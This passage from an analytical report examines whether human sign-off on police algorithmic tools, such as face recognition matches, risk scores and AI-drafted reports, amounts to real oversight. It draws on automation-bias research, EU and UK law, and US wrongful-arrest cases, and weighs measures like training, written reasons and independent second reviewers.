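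Refusals are the most direct evidence that an officer is deciding for herself, but only if they depend on whether the tool is right. An officer who rejects a random 5 per cent of outputs to show that she is paying attention changes some outcomes without using her judgement. By contrast, participants in Carragher, Sturman and Hancock's face-matching experiment rejected about 55 per cent of the system's wrong verdicts and 7 per cent of its right ones, so the system did not decide for them.

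A low refusal rate is weak evidence that a tool in effect decides, because a careful officer will also accept nearly everything from a very accurate tool. As with VioGén's risk levels, a force would need to know how often its officers accepted wrong outputs.

The same person may also pass one test and fail another. A judge has full authority to refuse a warrant application. But if a detective leaves out the evidence against a face match, as Robert Dillon's lawsuit alleges a detective did, the judge has no independent information to challenge the match, and the judge's approval only appears to be a separate check on the software.

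When several people handle an output, one real check can be enough. In the London trials, street officers never refused a control room decision to stop somebody, but the control room rejected 16 of 42 alerts. The danger is greater when each person assumes another has checked the output. A force would therefore have to apply the tests to everyone who handles an output and find out what each of them compares.

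### A shift with 300 outputs

A workload can leave too little time for real checks. In a hypothetical case, one officer reviews 300 outputs in an eight-hour shift without a break, an average of 96 seconds each. A real check, such as opening the person's record and comparing it with the evidence, takes ten minutes.

- Average time for each output: 8 × 3,600 ÷ 300 = 96 seconds
- Real checks possible in the shift: 8 × 60 ÷ 10 = 48
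- Outputs left without one: 300 − 48 = 252, or 84 per cent

These 48 checks would leave the officer no time even to glance at the other outputs. If 15 of the 300 outputs are wrong and she chooses which to check at random, she will check only two or three of the wrong ones on average. Checking all 300 would take 50 hours, or more than six shifts. However conscientious she is, she cannot properly check most of the outputs she approves.

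She could do better by sorting the outputs first. At 30 seconds each, this would take two and a half hours and leave time for 33 real checks. It would work if no more than 33 outputs were doubtful and she could spot them that quickly. Some errors are easy to see, such as a suspect recorded as 20 years older than the man in the footage. False face matches are harder to spot, because the software has selected people who look alike.

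At the reported Lavender pace of 20 seconds per output, one person could approve 1,440 outputs in the same shift. Twenty seconds is reasonable for rejecting a blurred photograph but far too short for finding out who somebody is and what he has done. A force therefore has to decide what its officers must check before it can say how many outputs they can handle.

The average time per alert can also overstate how long an officer has to assess one. Nine alerts in an eight-hour deployment would leave an average of more than 50 minutes for each, but a person who walks past a camera may be gone within seconds.

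Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a faster way of attacking cannot then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. The same reasoning applies to a police force that gives one officer 300 outputs to review. The force could hire more reviewers, raise the threshold so that fewer outputs reach her, or stop treating her approval as proof that she has checked them.

### Where the comparison with weapons fails

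Most outputs of police decision-support tools start a process that somebody can still stop, whereas nobody can undo a military strike that kills the wrong person. An officer can let a person go after checking his identity, and a prosecutor can drop a charge. A careless approval at the start does less harm if someone properly checks the case later, so a police force may reasonably accept a quicker initial check before a short conversation than before an arrest.

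However, stopping the process does not always repair the damage. Dropping the charges did not undo the losses that Jalil Richardson describes. A low risk level can be as final as a strike if police leave a woman unprotected and her partner kills her. Because the harm then comes from what the police did not do, it may be harder to trace back to the output.

The laws governing war and policing also differ. In war, soldiers may attack enemy fighters but must distinguish them from civilians and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Police generally need grounds for suspecting a particular person before arresting them, and may use force only when it is necessary and proportionate. So even if a certain level of human control is enough for attacking a military target, it may not be enough for an arrest.

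Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) applies human rights law to autonomous weapons that police might use. Under that law, force must be necessary and proportionate, and lethal force must be a last resort to protect life. In the report's account, an officer judges whether someone is a threat by interpreting tone of voice, facial expressions and the rest of the situation. To choose how much force to use, she weighs factors she cannot quantify, such as the person's mental state. She can also try to calm the person by talking before she uses any force.

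Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could do these things well enough. It adds that people might not know how to behave when facing an armed machine, and that the machine might mistake their fear for a threat. Protests would be especially difficult, because peaceful and violent people may stand side by side, and someone in a gas mask may be doing nothing wrong. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, has said that during an assembly police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons.

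Part of this case is a prediction that machines would misjudge threats, and that objection would lose force if they learned to read a crowd better than officers do. Human Rights Watch, which helped to found the campaign for a treaty on such weapons, also argues that letting a machine decide to kill somebody violates human dignity because the machine cannot understand the value of a life, an objection that better technology would not remove.

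An obvious objection to comparing a face search or a risk score to an autonomous weapon is that a person decides what to do with the result. Human Rights Watch accepts this for military decision-support systems, which it doesn't class as autonomous weapons because they don't select and engage targets without human intervention. The objection is even stronger for police tools. A face recognition system cannot fire a gun or handcuff anyone, and an officer who uses force after an alert has made a further decision. The argument against armed police robots therefore doesn't show that police should stop using face recognition.

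Where the human check takes place affects what the person checking can take into account. An officer who meets a person in the street can hear his explanation and see that he is frightened, but a colleague who approves the alert from a remote screen cannot. If the street officer treats that approval as final, the decision goes ahead without the information that Human Rights Watch considers essential to human judgement.

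The reply also leaves open whether an empty approval should count as human intervention. Letting it count is practical when classifying equipment, because lawyers need to know a system's category before anybody uses it, and they could hardly do so if the category changed whenever an operator got tired. But if the rules on autonomous weapons depended only on that classification, a government could escape them by adding a button that operators always press.

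Human Rights Watch avoids this problem by separating how a system is classified from whether people control it. In its 2026 briefing, it does not class decision-support systems as autonomous weapons, but it still demands meaningful human control over them, at a speed and scale that people can cope with. Police tools can be treated the same way. A face search counts as decision support if an officer must approve it, and the five tests assess whether that officer has any real influence on the result.

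## What is human sign-off meant to achieve, and what does the law require?

Human sign-off requires a named person to approve an output before anybody acts on it. It has several aims, and a signature can serve one but fail the others. One aim is to catch errors. Another is to have a person make the decisions that the law leaves to people because they call for discretion. Sign-off is also meant to give courts and investigators somebody to hold responsible, and to give the person affected someone who can explain what happened.

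| Aim | What the person who signs must be able to do | How the signature can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Notice when the output is wrong | She has no evidence except the output |
| Using discretion | Decide what to do about a correct output | Her force expects an arrest after every match |
| Fixing responsibility | Answer for the decision afterwards | She had no time to check, so blaming her is unfair |
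| Giving an explanation | Tell the person why, in terms he can dispute | She knows only that the software returned his name |

If an officer approves a wrong face match after a three-second glance, the record shows who is responsible, but she has not caught the error. A skilled reviewer in a remote control room may catch most errors, but if she only radios "stop him", the officers on the street cannot tell the man why he was stopped.

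Discretion matters even when the software is right. At Tooting Broadway, for example, officers took no action on most of the correct alerts. Greater accuracy makes sign-off less necessary for catching errors, but someone still has to decide whether a correct match justifies an arrest.

English law already gives that decision to the arresting officer personally. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1997), the House of Lords held that a superior's order to arrest does not by itself give an officer reasonable grounds for suspicion. But she can base her suspicion on what others tell her, and in *Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire* (2001) the Court of Appeal accepted an entry on the police computer as enough. Neither case involved software that picks out a suspect on its own, so it is uncertain how far an officer may rely on a face recognition alert.

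An explanation is useful only if it includes the step that mattered. Criminal Legal News, an American legal magazine, describes cases built on evidence that police found later, such as a vehicle or a confession, while the algorithmic step that first connected the defendant to the crime stays hidden. The defendant's lawyer cannot challenge a step she does not know about, no matter who signed off on it.

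### The EU: two checkers, except perhaps for the police

The European Union's AI Act treats many police tools as high-risk, including face recognition and software that predicts who will become a victim of crime. Article 14 requires suppliers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

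The person overseeing the system must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the EU AI Act describes as a tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on the output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act names and, as far as they know, the first named in any EU law.

The duty is weaker than it sounds, because it requires suppliers only to make awareness of automation bias possible, not to show that overseers rely on the system appropriately. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that it falls on the wrong party. Suppliers control the design, but the body using the system controls workload, motivation and organisation, which also contribute to automation bias. That body must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the awareness duty does not apply to it.

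Enforcing the duty would also be difficult. To prove that an overseer showed automation bias, a regulator would often need to know the right decision, which Laux and Ruschemeier doubt anyone can establish in many cases. They suggest that the technical standards now being prepared should refer to current research on the bias.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a street against a watchlist. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each of them would accept half of all false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept only a quarter. This works only if the checks are separate. In Skitka's flight experiments, crews of two made as many errors as people flying alone.

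But EU or national law can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate. The exception therefore covers the officials most likely to detain someone because of a match.

These Article 14 duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for police tools of this kind. Some older rules already apply. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned most live face recognition by police in public places. Where an exception allows it, officers may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the output. The EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive restricts solely automated decisions by police more generally.

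If "solely" is read literally, any human approval would satisfy such a rule. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice took a stricter view of similar wording in the General Data Protection Regulation, which governs most uses of personal data outside policing. A German agency calculated credit scores, which banks used in deciding whether to lend. The court held that the scoring was itself an automated decision if the banks drew strongly on it. This reasoning comes close to judging autonomy by function. The ruling does not settle whether Spanish police draw too strongly on VioGén when they keep 95 per cent of its risk levels, because a different law applies and the court set no figure.

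### Britain: when is human involvement meaningful?

The leading British judgment is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live face recognition in Cardiff. The Court of Appeal found it unlawful, mainly because the rules left officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

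The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. It relied partly on an officer reviewing each match before anybody intervened. The judges considered this review important but not enough to meet the force's duty to investigate possible bias, because people make mistakes too, particularly in identifying others. They did not find that the software was biased.

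The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act sets no minimum review time and requires no specific check, so courts and the data protection regulator will have to decide whether a 20-second approval is meaningful.

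If police take a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, the person affected is normally entitled to be told about it, make representations, have a human intervene and contest the result. These four safeguards do not apply if an officer's involvement counts as meaningful, because the law does not then treat the decision as solely automated. A force therefore has a reason to describe an officer's quick approval as meaningful involvement.

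Police can also withhold the safeguards for solely automated decisions, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Somebody should therefore catch any error eventually, but the suspect may never get an explanation. There may be good reason for this, since telling a suspect about a match could prompt him to flee.

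The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, adopted a covenant on artificial intelligence in 2023. Forces promised to use AI in ways that are lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. The covenant can influence what forces buy and publish, but it gives someone who is wrongly stopped no enforceable rights.

In 2026, the High Court rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy by Shaun Thompson, whom officers had held in London after a false match, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. They argued that the policy still gave officers too much choice about where to use the cameras, much as the South Wales rules had. The case was about the force's policy, so the result doesn't show that the officers were right to disregard Thompson's identity documents.

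### America: what counts as corroboration?

Several American states regulate the evidence behind an arrest more directly. In Washington State, if agencies use face recognition to make decisions with legal effects, trained people with the authority to change those decisions must give them "meaningful human review". The state also forbids police to use a match as the sole basis for probable cause. Maryland has a similar ban and requires additional, independently obtained evidence. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a New Jersey committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

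A rule that bars officers from relying solely on a match leaves a large gap if a line-up built around the software's candidate counts as the second piece of evidence.

Detroit closed much of this gap in 2024, when it settled with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested for shoplifting. The city paid him $300,000 and accepted new rules. Its police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face match, or only on a match followed by a line-up. They need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they can hold the line-up. The settlement, which binds only Detroit, also required training and an audit of earlier cases.

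Before these rules existed, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. White reports in *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* that the victim had picked her from a line-up after a face search. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. The officer was not immediately aware of evidence that ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

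### The ruling in Osorio's case

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky reached a different result in a case with no witness. *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, an account of the opinion in the Argentine legal newspaper Diario Judicial, gives the facts as the plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, alleges them.

In August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The cashier refused because they thought his Texas driving licence was fake, and he left. A camera had filmed his face clearly. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still through face recognition software, which linked it to a police photograph of Osorio and to a Facebook profile under another name. Kilmer concluded that the profile was also Osorio's, though the record does not show why. In the pictures before the court, Osorio and the suspect were both Black men with facial hair, but their heads,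 features, haircuts and complexions differed.

Kilmer wrote in his sworn complaint that he had found the photograph using investigative tools, and that it matched the man in the video. He did not mention face recognition. Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he stayed in jail until he got bail on 24 January. A grand jury indicted him in March. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after he showed that he was at work in Nebraska when the man presented the cheque.

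Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. Kilmer asked Judge S. Chad Meredith to decide the case in his favour on the written pleadings, before either side had gathered evidence. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

A warrant normally protects the officer who obtained it. He loses that protection if he made false or misleading statements to get it, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and the rest of the application could not establish probable cause. Meredith reasoned that without Kilmer's claim about the photographs, the complaint described a crime but did not connect Osorio to it.

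Meredith concluded that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech, which relayed a Reuters report. Kilmer cited an earlier case, *Snyder v. United States*, in which an officer had not verified information from an FBI file. Meredith answered that failing to check the FBI's work differs from doing nothing to corroborate an AI result, and that nobody in *Snyder* had accused the officer of misleading a judge.

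Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. He argued that Osorio could name no earlier ruling against relying on face recognition alone. Meredith held that Osorio did not need one, because earlier cases had already established that police may not base probable cause on unreliable evidence or obtain an arrest through recklessly false statements. He added that the violation was obvious anyway. To illustrate, he imagined a detective who asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether each passer-by robbed the bank, and then tells a judge that he used investigative tools.

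Meredith conceded that face recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, a point that matters more than he allowed. In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, where half of the people sought were in the database, about 97 per cent of the searches that returned a candidate had found the right person, which is more than probable cause requires. However, a detective rarely knows that proportion, and Kilmer could allegedly see that the two men looked different. Unquestioning trust was unreasonable on those facts even if the software is usually right. The ruling is less helpful when the image is good and the resemblance is close, because careful detectives might disagree about the match.

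Osorio has not won his case. Meredith said that evidence might show the investigation involved more than Osorio alleges, in which case Kilmer could still get immunity. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. He had 14 days to answer the amended complaint, and the judge set a hearing on the timetable for 19 November 2026. A trial judge's decision also does not bind other courts.

Taken together, the ruling and Woodruff's case leave a detective open to liability for having no corroboration and hiding that fact, but a detective with weak corroboration may be safe. Jalil Richardson's case is probably closer to Woodruff's, because two witnesses picked him from line-ups.

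### When an officer signs a drafted report

Judges have to rely on police reports, and software now writes some of the text in them. The law professor Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that a police report is often the only official record of an incident and that it influences decisions from probable cause to plea bargaining. An officer checking a draft can compare it with her own memory of the incident, which she can't do when checking a facial recognition match for a stranger. Her memory helps only if she was paying attention during the incident and reads the draft.

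Associated Press' *Judge warns of AI-written immigration use-of-force reports* (2025) describes a case in which the draft contained little of the officer's memory. In a footnote to an opinion, a federal judge criticised immigration agents for using artificial intelligence to write reports on their use of force. A body camera had recorded one agent giving ChatGPT a brief description and some pictures and asking for a narrative. The judge had found discrepancies between official accounts and the footage. An agent who signs such a report takes responsibility for details he may never have observed.

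Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 524 has required police reports written wholly or partly by artificial intelligence to disclose that fact and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that she has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. Her agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage the software drew on.

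The officer's signature makes her answerable, and the stored draft lets a defence lawyer see what she changed. The draft cannot show how carefully she read the parts she left alone. If she changed nothing in 50 reports, the drafts may all have been accurate, or she may have stopped reading them.

An Arizona case shows what can happen when a court is told that AI helped write a police report but is not given the draft. In October 2026, a state trooper arrested a man for drink-driving after allegedly seeing him driving at over 100 miles an hour, smelling alcohol on his breath and finding open containers in the car. The trooper's report ended with a notice that an AI tool called Truleo had helped write it and that all the facts came from his own account. According to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*, Commissioner Daniel Fenzel could not tell how much of the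 narrative the software had written, because the trooper's original account was not attached. Fenzel could not determine probable cause and released the man, whom prosecutors later charged.

Fenzel had a reason to ask for the original, but his decision also gives officers a reason not to mention the software if no law requires them to. The Florence detective's alleged silence became known only through a lawsuit. Disclosure rules work better if agencies must also keep the material a judge would need to answer Fenzel's question.

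### Green's case against relying on sign-off

The legal scholar Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, some stress the official's freedom to override the software, and the most demanding require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches share a fault:

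1. Government algorithms can be wrong or biased, and they apply fixed rules to people whose circumstances differ.
2. Policymakers accept these tools on the condition that a person oversees each decision.
3. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do the oversight that policymakers expect.
4. The condition therefore leaves much of the danger in place.
5. Because the condition makes a tool look safe, it helps agencies to adopt tools that they ought to reject.
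6. When something goes wrong, suppliers and agencies can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

If Green is right, a sign-off rule can be worse than no rule, because it discourages people from asking whether an agency should have the tool at all. He proposes that an agency explain in writing why a tool suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the tool improves people's decisions. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the tool. Green does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone, or that they should never use them.

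Most of the argument depends on the third premise, which the word "reliably" makes hard to dispute. In some conditions, people do some of what policymakers expect of them. They missed many of the system's errors in the face-matching experiments, but child-welfare workers in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were too low, and control-room staff in the London trials probably prevented some wrong stops.

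There is less evidence for the fifth premise. A promise of human review plausibly makes a tool easier to approve, and Washington State's law makes review a condition of use. But showing that the promise leads agencies to adopt bad tools would require comparing what they adopt with and without it. A court also need not accept the promise as sufficient, since the judges in *Bridges* told the force to investigate its software as well.

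The sixth premise fits much of what happens after a wrongful arrest. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after St Louis police ran a face search on an image of a masked man. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* reports that when Gatlin added Amazon Web Services to his lawsuit, the company replied that its terms forbid police to use its face comparison feature in criminal investigations. Florence's police policy likewise told detectives that a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation. This is sensible advice, but it also lets a department say that the detective broke the rules.

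American law reinforces this. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city is not liable for an officer's constitutional violation merely because it employs the officer. The plaintiff has to trace the violation to the city's own policy or custom, which can include a failure to train. Jason Killinger is trying to do this in Reno, Nevada, where an officer arrested him after a casino's system labeled him a "100% match" for a banned customer. IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest* reports that a judge has let him add the city as a defendant over its training of officers. He still has to prove the claim.

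Sometimes it is fair to blame the person who signed, though. Kilmer had a clear picture, a policy that warned him and no apparent deadline. If Osorio's allegations are true, a better checklist or a different supplier would not excuse him. But when an officer has 96 seconds for each of 300 outputs, her superiors deserve most of the blame for what she misses.

### Does imperfect review still help?

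One reply to Green is that a check can be worth having even if it often fails. Many safeguards in criminal justice miss errors, and we keep defence lawyers even though innocent people still go to prison. Whether imperfect review does more good than harm depends on how often the tool is wrong and how serious each kind of mistake is.

As a rough illustration, suppose officers reviewed live alerts as accurately as members of the public did in Carragher, Sturman and Hancock's experiment, rejecting 55 per cent of the false ones and 7 per cent of the correct ones. The first row is for a system that is wrong half the time, and the second uses the Metropolitan Police's figures for 2024–25.

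| Alerts | False alerts rejected | Correct alerts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 200, of which 100 are false | 55 | 7 |
| 2,077, of which 10 are false | 5 or 6 | about 145 |

Review is clearly worthwhile with the poor system, but with the good one, officers would wrongly reject about 26 correct matches for every false one they caught. Real officers would probably reject fewer alerts, both correct and false, because false ones are so rare. Even so, a police force can't assume that review will help with new software just because it helped with the old.

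The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they do. If rejecting a correct alert lets a man wanted for a minor offence walk on, and accepting a false one leads to a two-minute conversation, the review in the second row does more harm than good. If a false match could put somebody in jail for months, losing 26 leads to prevent it may be justified, especially when officers can look for other evidence and return to a lead they set aside.

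Removing sign-off would also cause problems not included in this arithmetic. Nobody could decide that a correct match did not justify an arrest. Anyone disputing a match would have to argue with an agency about its software, with no officer to question about what she saw. Police would also struggle to meet the legal tests for an arrest, which require a human to have grounds for suspicion.

Green's own remedy, public approval before a tool is used, has similar limits. A council or a public meeting can reject a biased tool, but it can also approve a bad one, and a detective still has to check the man's alibi when an accurate system returns the wrong man. Public approval could set conditions for the detective's review, such as how many outputs she has to review and what evidence she needs before she signs.

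## Which ways of making officers engage critically with outputs work?

Critical engagement means testing an output against other evidence and against the tool's known limits before deciding what to do about it. Sign-off records that somebody approved an output, whereas critical engagement is the work that ought to come before the approval. For a detective with a face search, it has five steps:

1. She knows what the tool measures, and that a high similarity score is not a probability of guilt.
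2. She forms a view first, by writing down what she can see of the offender before any candidate appears on her screen.
3. She looks for evidence that would contradict the match, such as a shift the candidate worked that day.
4. She records her reasons, including the facts that point the other way.
5. She can refuse the match without asking a supervisor's permission.

Her force decides whether she can refuse. The rest is largely up to her, provided she has the training and the time.

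The phrase comes from discussions of military decision support. The ICRC's *Expert Consultation report* (2024) came out of two consultations it held with the Geneva Academy, a law institute, on how armies use AI in deciding when to use force. Until then, most of the debate had focused on weapons that attack by themselves rather than the many tools that only advise. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC wrote that the outputs of such tools must support human decisions and not hinder or replace them.

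Bode (2025) explains in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* why putting a person at the end of the process is not enough. Rules that require a human seldom consider what that person needs or does badly, and they draw attention away from earlier stages, such as preparing the data. Some air-defence operators have only seconds to authorise fire, which in her view makes critical deliberation impossible, and training would not change that. Most ways of encouraging critical engagement therefore suit a detective reviewing face-search results better than an officer watching live alerts.

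### Warnings, training and practice with failures

The easiest measure is to add a warning, but a warning on every output does not show which output is wrong. That may be why the word "Verify" on the screen did not help the students in Skitka's second flight experiment.

Teaching students about omission and commission errors worked better than only telling them to verify the instructions. Students who were only told to verify followed 55 per cent of the wrong instructions, while those who had also learnt about the errors followed 43 per cent. Skitka counted only these two kinds of error, so it is unclear whether the training also made students reject correct instructions.

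Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result fits that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", since the lesson cut commission errors by about a third compared with ordinary training but left omission errors unchanged. This difference makes sense because a wrong instruction on the screen can remind a person of the lesson, but nothing appears to remind her when the tool misses something. A short lesson takes little enough time to be worth giving, but a force shouldn't count on it to stop a wrongful arrest.

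People may learn more from seeing a tool fail than from being told that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the aid miss faults, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen it miss faults relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully or make fewer commission errors.

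In a companion experiment, also with 24 people, practice with a failing aid did lead participants to check its diagnoses more thoroughly. People may therefore learn mainly about the kind of failure they have experienced. If so, call handlers who practise with false alarms might be no better at noticing when the software misses an emergency. But these experiments were small and could easily have missed a modest benefit that carried over from one kind of failure to another.

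Where false alerts are as rare as in London, officers get little practice at spotting them in their ordinary work. A force could add known false matches to reviewers' work, much as airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of bags. This is easiest with retrospective searches, because a reviewer can judge a planted match without anyone stopping an innocent person. It takes staff time, and reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. But the force would also learn how many false matches its reviewers accept, which it otherwise rarely knows.

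### Accountability and written reasons

People have a reason to check outputs when they know in advance that they will have to answer for their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that such accountability reduced both omission and commission errors, but only when participants were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. Participants made more errors when they were accountable only for keeping a symbol on target or were not accountable for anything.

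So it matters what people are held accountable for. An officer who expects questions about how many arrests she made has little more reason to check a match than the participants who were held accountable for the symbol. She has a better reason if she knows somebody will review a sample of her decisions, including the matches she rejected.

This result may not carry over to professionals. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they tried to make professional pilots feel accountable. Pilots already work under scrutiny, as police officers do, so telling them to expect more may change little. Accountability can also make people worse at weighing evidence. Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that people who expected to justify their judgements gave more weight to irrelevant facts, and Jovchevski and colleagues cite that study as grounds for scepticism. A detective who expects questions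 might pad her file with a candidate's old convictions, the kind of fact that misled people in Stewart and Kukucka's simulated searches.

Some organisations demand written reasons only from people who override a tool. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to disagree with the tool, because its output becomes the default and people have to defend their own judgement against it. They give the example of NarxCare, an American system that monitors prescriptions. Doctors who depart from its recommendations risk a reputation as "overprescribers" and could lose their licences.

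Requiring officers to give reasons for agreeing with the system, as well as for disagreeing, would make the two choices more equal, provided the force rejects empty reasons. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a person making a high-stakes decision needs reasons specific to the case, and that the system's record of usually being right is not enough. By that standard, an officer could cite a man's fingerprint on the till as a reason to arrest him, but not a "strong match".

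The nearest evidence on requiring written reasons is the study by Waardenburg and colleagues, in which police analysts who had to explain crime forecasts largely abandoned the forecasts. Having to give reasons can clearly change what people do, but that doesn't mean their decisions improved. Writing reasons for all 2,077 of London's alerts in 2024–25 would also have taken about 173 hours at five minutes each, nearly all of it spent on correct alerts. Requiring them only before an arrest or the search of a home would be more sensible.

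### Explanations from the software

Most of the evidence is discouraging about whether explaining why the software chose a face helps officers judge the choice, although it seems that it should. Research cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, including a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues, found that explanations did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them more likely to accept them. Explanations also made no significant difference to Dutch officers' trust.

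Part of the problem may be that people give an explanation more credit when it comes from a computer. In a 1998 experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues, 84 college students judged the same reasoning more objective and rational when they thought it came from an expert system rather than a human adviser.

Explanations also tend to be reasons to accept the output. A detective who reads that two faces have the same jaw has one more reason to agree with the software. Learning that the custody photo is eleven years old would instead give her something to look into. Explanations like this might work better, but they are really warnings about a particular output.

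### Judging before seeing the answer

An officer who has to commit to an answer before she sees the tool's output cannot simply adopt its answer as her first thought. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this design and two similar ones with 199 people choosing ingredients to lower the carbohydrates in meals. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately.

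However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Busy officers might therefore look for ways around such designs, and officers who don't enjoy effortful thinking might benefit least, even if they need the help most.

Another risk is that people who record their own view before seeing the AI's may stick to it too stubbornly. In a 2022 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded a provisional view first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. If the tool is very accurate, agreeing with it less often could lead to more mistakes.

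Writing down a first view also does not stop people from abandoning it, as the pathologists in Rosbach's study sometimes did. The surest benefit of this measure is that a force can see which officers change their minds after seeing an output, and sometimes whether they were right to.

Before a search, a detective can write down what the offender looks like, how the picture is connected to the crime, and what would rule a candidate out, even though she can't yet have a view about a stranger whose face she has never seen. In Angela Lipps's case, a detective who had written "no tattoo on the neck" would have had to explain the tattoo that Lipps's complaint describes, or drop Lipps as a suspect.

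Hiding similarity scores would stop them from influencing the comparison, but it would also hide which matches are doubtful. Mueller and colleagues recommend showing scores for that reason. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Parasuraman and Manzey list a lack of confidence information for individual cases among the conditions that worsen automation bias. A force could address both concerns by revealing the score only after the reviewer has recorded her comparison. The case for hiding a candidate's rank is stronger, since the fingerprint examiners in Dror's experiment favoured whichever print was at the top of the list.

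### A second reviewer

Two people may catch more errors than one if they work separately. In Skitka's experiment, two-person crews made as many errors as people flying alone, but the crew members did not work separately. Both watched the same screen and saw the same instructions at the same time, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. The experiment is therefore a better guide to how two officers would do looking at a match together than to how a reviewer would do without knowing the first result.

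People may also try less hard when others share the task. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as when they worked alone. A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved a match may likewise check it less carefully.

Keeping the first result from her removes that temptation, but both reviewers may still make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose half of all false matches are easy to spot and the other half are close lookalikes, and each reviewer accepts 10 per cent of the easy ones and 90 per cent of the lookalikes. Each reviewer then accepts half of all false matches.

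- Both accept, if their mistakes were unrelated: 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent
- Both accept, given the lookalikes: 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 41 per cent

The second reviewer removes nearly all the remaining easy errors but few of the lookalikes. Requiring two approvals also rejects more correct matches. If each reviewer independently rejects 7 per cent of them, as people did in Carragher, Sturman and Hancock's experiment, the pair will reject about 13.5 per cent.

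### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools that make an output harder to accept without thinking. One is the reflection machine, a program that asks the user questions and gives no answers. It might ask a detective why the system picked this candidate, what else could explain the resemblance, or what she has overlooked. Haselager and colleagues (2024) describe such programs for medical decisions. Grauwde and colleagues have worked on a version for face recognition in public safety that challenges people to examine the values behind their choices.

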